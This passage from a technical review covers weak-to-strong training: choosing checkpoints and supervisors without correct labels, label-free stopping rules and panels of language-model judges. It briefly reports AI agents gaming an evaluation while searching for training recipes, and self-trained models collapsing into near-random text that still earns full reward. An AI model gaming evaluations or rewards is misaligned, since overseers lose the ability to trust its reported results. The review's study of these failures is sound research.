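| Late | 8% | 0.60 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 71.6% |

Disagreement falls throughout, while accuracy rises and then falls. The early checkpoint has the most disagreement and is the least accurate, but the late checkpoint has the least disagreement and is 8.4 points less accurate than the middle one. Disagreement alone can't distinguish the period of improvement from the period of decline, because it falls in both. It falls by 20 points between the early and middle checkpoints, and 17 of those points come from mistakes that the student stopped making. It then falls by another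 12 points by the late checkpoint, of which 10.2 come from correct answers that the student stopped giving.

Oh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified image task with enough training images, the student reaches a point partway through training where it agrees with every correct training label and disagrees with every wrong one. At that point, the disagreement rate on the training images equals the supervisor's error rate, and q is 1. Some images in the task contain easy clues, some contain hard clues and some contain both. The supervisor can't use the hard clues, so it guesses on images that have only those. It labels the images with both kinds almost perfectly, and the student learns the hard clues from them.

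In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy labeled 20,000 images. The student trained on these labels became almost perfect on new images. At that point, it matched only about as many training labels as were correct. Further training improved its fit to the labels but made it less accurate. The researchers do not prove that this decline must happen, but they suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, those labels hardly affect training and the wrong ones have most of the influence. With only 2,000 images, the student was still more accurate than its supervisor after long training, so the last checkpoint is not always a bad choice.

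A developer who knew the supervisor's error rate could try stopping training when disagreement on the training items falls to that rate. This works if the student corrects every supervisor error and makes none of its own. In the imaginary run, this rule would stop training at 30% disagreement, before the best of the three checkpoints.

### What training too long costs

Burns and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not seen any item twice by then, so it can't have been memorizing individual labels through repetition, and it appeared to be learning the supervisor's characteristic errors. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

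To measure how much PGR was lost by training too long, they used correct labels to find the best checkpoint of each run. In reward modeling, this checkpoint's PGR was about 0.05 higher than the last one's. On the language tasks, it was about 0.15 higher than the last checkpoint's and 0.10 higher than that of the checkpoint chosen by early stopping on the supervisor's labels. Early stopping therefore recovered only about a third of the loss on these tasks.

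These figures may slightly overstate the loss, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest measured accuracy is partly due to luck. Chang and colleagues measured this effect in ordinary fine-tuning. They chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test items, then compared it with the last checkpoint on each half. It was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

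The confidence loss made the choice of checkpoint less important. For students much larger than their supervisors, the advantage of using correct labels instead of the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training fell from about 0.15 to 0.05. A recipe that discourages copying can therefore reduce the need for a good stopping rule.

Choosing checkpoints by their fit to the supervisor can also favor ones from too early in training, as it did for the agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*. Loss depends on the probabilities a model gives to the supervisor's exact words, so it can get worse while the model becomes better at completing tasks.

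### When the supervisor's labels are enough

Stopping training at the lowest held-out disagreement works if the supervisor's errors on the held-out items are unrelated to the student's. In that case, as in co-training, each student's error rate rises with its disagreement with the supervisor. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) describes a case where the same reasoning works and one where it fails. Its satellite images show several types of land, but each training label names only one.

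When the labels named one of the correct types at random, the model's score against the incomplete labels peaked at about the same time as its true score. When they named the dominant type, the model at first learned much as it did with random labels, but then began to name only the dominant type, as the labels did. A developer watching only the incomplete labels could mistake this change for progress. Errors from a weaker language model are probably closer to the second case, since Burns and colleagues found that students could learn them.

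### Watching for changes in predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose Label Wave, which counts how many predictions on the training set change from one pass to the next. It averages this count over several passes and stops training when the average reaches its first low point. The rule does not depend on how well the network fits its labels.

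Predictions become more stable as the network learns the task, less stable as it starts to fit wrong labels, and more stable again as it memorizes them. The rule uses the first low point in instability because a later one could mean that the network has memorized the wrong labels. In one experiment, after the network began to fit wrong labels, its predictions for more than half of the correctly labeled examples were no longer consistent over eight passes.

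Yuan and colleagues tested the method on images and news articles. In the experiments that added label errors artificially, between 10% and 80% of labels were wrong. In the main experiments, the chosen network's accuracy was on average less than one percentage point below that of the best checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, it was 81.6% accurate, compared with 77.4% to 80.3% for networks chosen with held-out data. Part of this advantage came from training on all the data.

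This is the most accurate label-free stopping rule in these tests, but none of the labels it was tested with came from a weaker model. The method also fails when labels contain few errors, because predictions may never go through an unstable phase. A developer fine-tuning a language model for less than one pass over the data would have to adapt it, for example by checking a fixed set of items every few hundred steps.

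Agreement among checkpoints has been less useful. Chang and colleagues repeated their test of this rule on 12 commonsense runs. The rule scored 1.08 points higher than selection by validation loss, but only 0.12 points higher than the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. In their mathematics runs, it did better than the last checkpoint in 12 of 19 configurations and worse in 7.

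Those students learned from correct answers. With a weak supervisor, the last checkpoint may be less accurate and so easier to beat, but the vote may be less accurate too. If seven of ten checkpoints come after the student has started copying the supervisor's errors, the most common answer to many questions will be one of those errors, and the rule would favor a late checkpoint. Agreement-on-the-line is also too imprecise to rank the checkpoints of a typical run.

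### When training rewards agreement

Agreement is an even worse guide when training rewards it directly. In one kind of self-training, a model answers each problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Training then reinforces the responses that reached that answer, so the model's own vote serves as the supervisor.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,400 mathematics problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as it did when trained with correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed just as agreement among its responses jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Its responses earned the full reward because they all matched.

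The model's KL divergence from its original version rose sharply at the same moment, so a sudden change might serve as a warning. But the decline isn't always sudden. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards that use no correct answers, and majority voting was one of the two that degraded most gradually. They varied four training settings for these rewards, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every case. Even with the most stable combination of settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

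The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to particular problems without changing its general behavior much. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of collapse without labels by training on fewer problems, though this doesn't identify the best checkpoint.

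*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that are wrong by chance, because the model gave too few responses, from votes that are wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong. More responses per problem help only with the first kind, so they would not remove the underlying error. If the errors are systematic, their contribution to the paper's error bound does not necessarily shrink as the training set grows.

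Ranking runs by their risk of collapse is easier than deciding whether to stop a particular one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) predicts collapse without labels, using the model before training. Its predictions ranked runs by risk, but they underestimated that risk and were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

In *EvalStop* (2026), outside evaluation worked much better than training loss for detecting training runs that exploit flaws in a learned reward. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of these runs and halted 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss leveled off at about the same point in both. A rule that used evaluation results halted 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it flagged were faulty.

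### A known-answer test of monitoring

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether label-free signals reveal that a network has lost something it had learned. The test used a form of self-supervised learning in which a network learns from unlabeled images by giving similar features to two versions of the same image. This method has no supervisor, so the signals don't measure student-supervisor disagreement, but developers use them for the same purpose, to judge whether training is still helping.

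Kakati generated the images from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati used a simple linear readout to predict the factors from the network's features. Kakati calls the readout's average R² on new images "readability", and a perfect readout would score 1. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak.

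Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and most of the 11 label-free signals kept improving. After the decline began, eight of them were consistently better for the declining runs than for comparable runs that had not declined. Kakati applied three standard methods for detecting sudden changes to every signal. Even the best combinations, chosen in hindsight, gave an alarm within ten passes of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. They also gave alarms in some runs that did not decline.

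The signals were no better for choosing a checkpoint. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the start of the decline. So did the one with the highest RankMe, a measure of how evenly the features use their available dimensions. For either choice, the median gap in readability from the best checkpoint was 0.21, the same as for keeping the last checkpoint.

One signal, LiDAR, did flag most declines on time, but only because of a mistake in how Kakati first computed it. LiDAR measures how evenly differences between groups of images spread across the network's features. The mistaken version used groups with the same energy but different shapes, which requires knowing the factors. Its value also rose during the decline, so using it as a quality score would still have led to choosing a late checkpoint. A sudden change in a signal can be a useful warning even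 when the direction of the change usually means improvement.

The experiment used one image generator, small networks and a simplified training recipe. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, did not decline in any of ten runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such declines happen in other settings.

### Checking checkpoints with known answers

Developers can sometimes make items with known answers with little effort. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a classifier that separates real astronomical events from false detections. Some events that the survey labels as false are real, so the checkpoint that best fits those labels may have learned to reject real events.

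The project therefore adds artificial events to the data and chooses a checkpoint based on the share of these events that each one misses. These anchors cover only one kind of mistake, because a classifier that labeled everything real would miss none of them. A developer would also need some items known to be false.

A few expert labels may be enough to rank two checkpoints if overfitting is severe. If the late checkpoint in the imaginary run differs from the middle one only where it has switched to the supervisor's answer, the middle checkpoint is right on 85% of the items where they differ. If an expert labels 20 of these items, the middle checkpoint has about a 93% chance of being right on at least 15, a result that would be unlikely if the two were equally accurate. Detecting differences as small as those between the last checkpoint and the ones Chang and colleagues selected requires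 much larger samples.

### What selecting for disagreement rewards

Recipes that use the same labels also share a supervisor, but they can change the student in more ways than further training does. On a two-answer task, D is a + b and the gain is a − b, where *a* is the share of items that only the student gets right and *b* the share that only the supervisor does. Across any set of recipes,

covariance of D and accuracy = variance of a − variance of b

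A positive covariance means that recipes with more disagreement tend to be more accurate. This happens only if the recipes differ more in how many of the supervisor's errors they correct than in how many new errors they add. The formula applies to checkpoints too. Early in the imaginary run, the number of new errors changes most, so less disagreement is better. Later, the number of corrections changes most, so more disagreement is better. Measuring either variance requires correct labels.

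A recipe can easily raise disagreement without helping. The table starts from the middle checkpoint and compares two changes to it.

| Student | Only student right (a) | Only supervisor right (b) | Disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Random tenth of answers flipped | 15% | 11% | 26% | 74% |
| Fewer supervisor errors copied | 21% | 5% | 26% | 86% |

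Randomly flipping a student's predictions raises its disagreement with the supervisor if disagreement is below 50%, and lowers its accuracy if accuracy is above 50%. An unstable learning rate, too little training or a programming error could have a similar effect. Selecting for disagreement would favor students degraded in any of these ways over the original student, and could not distinguish them from a student whose training recipe led it to copy fewer errors. The confidence loss reduced copying in the OpenAI experiments, but also left one BoolQ student less accurate than its supervisor.

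Running each recipe twice can expose some of the noise. If two otherwise identical students each had a random tenth of their answers flipped, they would disagree with each other on 18% of items. A recipe that corrected the same errors every time would produce much less disagreement between runs. This check can't detect damage that repeats across runs, such as every student failing on long questions because of the recipe.

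The more recipes a developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them will raise disagreement in an unintended way. Disagreement is very easy to raise. A student that answered at random would disagree with the supervisor on 50% of items. A student that reversed every one of the supervisor's answers would disagree on 100%, but its accuracy would be 30% if the supervisor's were 70%. Searching for the lowest disagreement instead would favor students that copy all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

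Automated research makes such large searches practical. The agents in Anthropic's experiment spent 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 looking for better recipes. Although the PGR they were trying to raise depends on correct labels, Anthropic reports that they gamed the evaluation in ways its researchers had not anticipated. The label-free rewards that He and colleagues tested failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole response produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low uncertainty per word produced repetition.

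Disagreement can still rule out some recipes, because a student's gain cannot exceed its disagreement rate. If an expert audit shows that one recipe gains at least 5 points over the supervisor, any recipe with less than 5% disagreement must be worse, and the developer can discard it without further labeling.

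## Ranking several supervisors by other label-free signals

To rank supervisors by disagreement, a developer has to train a student on each supervisor's labels, and the ranking still doesn't account for the supervisors' own accuracy. They might get a better ranking by comparing the internal representations of the student and supervisor, checking how often the supervisors agree with one another, or finding which supervisor's answer is closest to the student's.

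### Comparing what the two models can represent

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) treat fine-tuning as training a linear head on a fixed representation, as Charikar and colleagues do. The supervisor's head learns from correct labels, so in their analysis its errors come mainly from answer patterns that its representation cannot produce. The student can copy only the part of those errors that its own representation can produce. A supervisor therefore does the most harm when its representation cannot produce answer patterns that the student could have learned.

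To measure this, a developer runs both models on n unlabeled inputs. For each model, K is an n × n table of how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are (their inner products, divided by n). The developer then computes

P = K(K + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β is a positive number that stands for regularization. P acts on a list of n answers, one per input. It breaks the list into independent patterns and multiplies each by λ/(λ + β), where λ is the pattern's strength in K. With β = 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.9 keeps 90% of its size and one of strength 0.01 keeps only 9%. P is therefore approximately a projection onto the answers that the model can easily express.

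Let P_w be this matrix for the supervisor, P_s the one for the student, and y the list of correct answers. Applying I − P_w to y leaves what the supervisor cannot learn, and applying P_s to the remainder keeps what the student can express. If S* is the same student trained on correct labels, then under their assumptions

average of (S − S*)² ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

With little regularization, the student's error is roughly this gap plus the error of S*, which is the same for every supervisor.

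Since y is unknown, Xue and colleagues use the worst case. Their metric, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, is the largest factor by which the two steps together can multiply the length of any list of answers. The gap is at most the metric squared times the average squared label, apart from a small error term. The average squared label does not depend on the supervisor, so a smaller metric means a smaller upper bound on the errors that the student inherits. Computing the metric requires no correct labels or trained students.

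In one of their examples, the supervisor's only useful feature mixes the correct answer with noise, and the correct answer accounts for a share η of the feature's variance. The student's representation contains the correct answer itself. The table compares two such supervisors.

| Share of signal (η) | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit on new inputs | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
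| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The misfit is the same for both supervisors, although one student's error is more than twice the other's, but the metric ranks the supervisors correctly. The student has enough irrelevant features to fit its training labels almost perfectly, so the misfit on the training items would be close to zero for both supervisors.

The metric doesn't account for which patterns the task uses. In Li and Cai's example, one supervisor sees only u and another sees only v. The student's single feature, u − v + 2z, overlaps equally with both supervisors, so the metric is 0.91 for each, but the students' errors are 4.83 and 7.5. The metric also takes the worst case, so it is close to 1 whether a supervisor completely lacks one or fifty of the patterns that the student strongly expresses.

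Different ways of comparing the student's and supervisor's representations can favor opposite supervisors. Under the noise assumption of Dong and colleagues, a supervisor is better when its representation overlaps less with the student's. Xue and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the supervisor's representation, so in their analysis a supervisor is better when it covers more of what the student can express.

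### Tests on 200 supervisors

Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Supervisors | Student | Tasks | What fine-tuning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 small transformers | MolBERT | Three molecular properties | Head only |
| 22 text-embedding models | NV-Embed-v2 | Two sets of moral judgments | Head only |
| 28 small language models | Qwen-7B | Science questions, product reviews, everyday situations | Whole network |

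They report a strong rank correlation between the metric and the student's error on all eight datasets. The language-model result is the most surprising, because the theory does not cover fine-tuning a whole network. For these models, the correlation was still about 0.6 with the worst settings they tried. If the two quantities were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that the metric puts about three in ten pairs of supervisors in the wrong order.

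The metric has four settings, a β and a cutoff α for each of the two kinds of model. The cutoff removes the weaker components of a model's representations. Xue and colleagues set all four to 0.1 for the molecular tasks and used one combination for both sets of moral judgments. For the language models, they tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best. Identifying the best combination requires correct labels, because it depends on the students' true errors. They also used activations from all the layers in this experiment because the last layer alone had given worse results, and a developer without labels could not have made that comparison either. The 0.6 is therefore a better guide than the best result to what such a developer could expect, though it still depends on trying sensible settings.

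The metric predicted student error better than two simple alternatives, the size of the supervisor's activations and the number of dimensions left after the cutoff. Both alternatives did poorly among the smaller language models. In the molecular experiment, some supervisors with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than others with a hidden size of 128, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining, and the metric reflected this trend.

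Xue and colleagues did not compare the metric with disagreement or with the supervisor's own accuracy, so their experiments show that the metric is informative but not that it is better than disagreement. Many of the supervisors were also easy to tell apart. The small transformers, for example, were pretrained for between 1 and 50 passes. Ranking several well-trained supervisors of similar quality would be harder.

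### Inferring reliability from a panel

Developers who use language models as judges also have to decide, without an answer key, which ones to trust. Most methods for this derive from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has a hidden correct class and that each judge has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each correct class. It also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the correct class, as in the three-classifier calculation.

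The method starts with a guess at the correct classes, such as the majority vote. It estimates every judge's table as if the guess were right, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a judge with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a 90% accurate judge and 0.41 for a 60% accurate one. If five 60% accurate judges answer "yes" and one 90% accurate judge answers "no", the probability that the correct answer is "no" is about 54%.

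Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, adapt this idea to judges that compare two responses. Each language model under evaluation has a quality score s, and each judge k has a discrimination parameter γ:

probability that judge k prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random. The method estimates the scores and the γ values together from the judges' choices. It assumes that every γ is positive, because otherwise flipping the sign of every score and every γ would fit the data equally well.

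In one test, they combined two judges they had identified in advance as good with six they considered worse. The two good judges received the highest values of γ, 3.51 and 2.91. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the judge with a γ of 3.51 would pick the better model 85% of the time, while the lowest-rated judge, with a γ of 0.05, would do so 51% of the time. This is some evidence that the method can rank the judges themselves. But one of the supposedly worse judges received 2.84, almost as much as the second good one. Both good judges also came from the same company, Moonshot AI, so shared habits may have raised their ratings.

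Weighting the judges also improved the rankings of the evaluated models. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, treating them as equal gave biased scores, and collecting more data reduced the estimated uncertainty without correcting the bias.

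*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) applies a similar model to numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. Each judge has a discrimination and a set of thresholds that describe how leniently it uses the scale. Because the model treats the scale as ordered, it describes a judge with far fewer numbers than Dawid and Skene's model does. On a five-point scale, it uses one discrimination and four thresholds per judge, compared with 20 free probabilities in Dawid and Skene's. The model also uses ratings on one quality, such as coherence, as evidence about related ones, such as relevance.

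Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The table shows average rank correlations with the human ratings, including those for the single judge that agreed most with the rest of its panel.

| Items | Plain average | Most-agreeing judge | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
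| 50 summaries | 0.518 | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| 1,600 summaries | 0.543 | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| 50 dialogue responses | 0.715 | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| 360 dialogue responses | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| 50 translations | 0.441 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.434 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

AGORA was the most accurate of these in every row, but it beat the plain average by at most 0.027. The most-agreeing judge did worse than the plain average in four of the six rows, so a developer who used agreement to pick one supervisor would often have done better by averaging all the supervisors' ratings. The experiment measured the quality of the combined ratings and did not test whether the estimated reliabilities ranked the judges correctly.

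Human ratings are also an imperfect standard on subjective tasks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) found that when six people rated software commit messages on a five-point scale, their ratings differed by at least two points for nearly half of the messages. On these disputed messages, GPT-4 seemed better than the human raters at judging how well a message explained a change. This advantage shrank when the researchers scored people the same way as the model, by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the others.

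### When the panel shares a bias

All three models assume that judges make mistakes independently, given the quality of the item. *AGORA* partly tests what happens when this assumption fails. Between 39 and 46 of the panels on each benchmark contained two judges from the same family, and on average AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of them. But shared mistakes also affect the plain average, so this result does not show that AGORA can correct them. Ahn acknowledges that the combined scores inherit any bias common to all the judges.

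Suppose three supervisors give identical answers to yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time, while two others are right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The Dawid-Skene model will estimate that the three identical supervisors are always right, just as the three-classifier calculation does for a supervisor whose student copies it. It will estimate that the other two are right only 64% of the time, which is how often they agree with the identical three. A developer who followed these estimates would choose one of the three less accurate supervisors.

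*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how far real panels can be from independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language-model judges, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

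All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. No weighting of the judges could have recovered the correct answer on those items, because none of them gave it.

Xu, Tan and colleagues interpret the discrimination parameter as a measure of how sharply a judge follows the panel's overall ranking, and they warn against treating it as a measure of correctness. A judge that resisted a bias shared by the rest of the panel could therefore receive a low value. They leave shared biases to future work and recommend panels from several model families. However, accurate models often make the same errors even when they come from different companies.

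Knowing exactly how large each supervisor's error is would not be enough to choose which ones to train on. Li and Cai show that combining supervisors can make their labels more accurate without improving a student trained on them. Suppose one supervisor's error is u + 2v and another's is u − 2v, where u and v are unrelated and each has variance 1. Each supervisor's error has variance 5, but averaging their labels cancels v and reduces the variance to 1. If the student can represent u but not v, it inherits only u whether it trains on one supervisor or on the average, so adding the second supervisor does not help.

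### Letting the student choose the supervisor

The student's answers can show which supervisor to consult on each item. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) first trains the student on labels from a generalist. The student then predicts an answer for each unlabeled item, and the method assigns the item to the specialist that gives this answer the highest probability. The student trains on the chosen specialists' labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

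The specialist's label can differ from the student's answer. A student might mistake one bird species for another in a photograph. Its answer is still closest to those of the bird specialist, which may label the photograph correctly.

A filter then removes labels that look unreliable. Liu and Alahi train a separate student for each specialist and keep a label only if that student roughly agrees with both the label and the general student's prediction. In their experiments, rough agreement meant agreement among the top three classes.

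Liu and Alahi reverse the misfit argument by treating closeness to the student as a sign that a supervisor is qualified, and large disagreement as a sign that its label is wrong. Both arguments can be right, because the misfit theorem concerns one supervisor across all items, while their method compares several supervisors on a single item. But a developer who adapted their method to rank whole supervisors would prefer the one that disagrees least with the student.

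They tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using AlexNet for the supervisors and the much stronger DINOv2 for the student. Two, four or eight specialists divided the classes equally. With a perfect choice of specialist for each image, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' combined accuracy by more than 5 points. When the student chose instead, accuracy rose about two-thirds as much. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with one generalist. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of picture, six specialists raised PGR by 14% to 17%.

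In the ImageNet test, the student's choice was easy because each specialist covered different classes and the student only had to place an image in the right group of 125. The rule is much less useful when supervisors answer the same questions and differ in reliability. Suppose a student is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. Supervisor X is right on 80%, including every question the student gets right. Supervisor Y is right on 85%, and its mistakes are independent of the student's and X's. If at least one supervisor agrees with the student, the rule selects a label that matches the student's answer. The label differs only when both supervisors disagree with the student, which happens on 8.5% of questions. The student is wrong on all of those, so the labels are 70% + 8.5% = 78.5% accurate, which is worse than using either supervisor alone. The top-three filter would not help, since it never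 rejects anything when there are only two possible answers.

Liu and Alahi tested only image classification, with fixed representations and linear heads, and left open whether the method works for language or reward modeling.

### Choosing among the signals

None of these experiments compared its signal with disagreement between a supervisor and the trained student, so the table lists only what each signal requires and what researchers have used it to rank.

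| Signal | Access needed | Main assumption | What it has ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error minus misfit | Each supervisor's true error and a student trained on its labels | The student can represent the truth | Students of eight supervisors, finding the best on two of three datasets |
| Representation metric | Both models' internal activations on unlabeled inputs | Supervisors' errors come from what they cannot represent | Supervisors on eight datasets, with some settings chosen using labels |
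| Reliability from a panel | Several judges' answers to the same items | Judges' errors are independent, given the truth | Mostly the items or models being judged, with one small test on judges |
| Closeness to the student | The student's answers and the supervisors' probabilities | The student can recognize which supervisor is qualified | Specialists for individual images |

The representation metric can't rank a set of candidates that includes human experts, because nobody can extract a person's internal representation in the form it needs. A panel method needs only the experts' answers, but experts with the same training may share blind spots.

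For models, the main advantage of the representation metric is that it takes less computation. Comparing 28 supervisors by disagreement means training 28 students, while the metric only requires running each pretrained model on a set of unlabeled inputs. A developer could use it to shorten a long list before training any students, but if it wrongly eliminated a good supervisor, there would be no student to reveal the mistake. The developer could catch such a mistake by keeping one or two low-ranked supervisors on the list.
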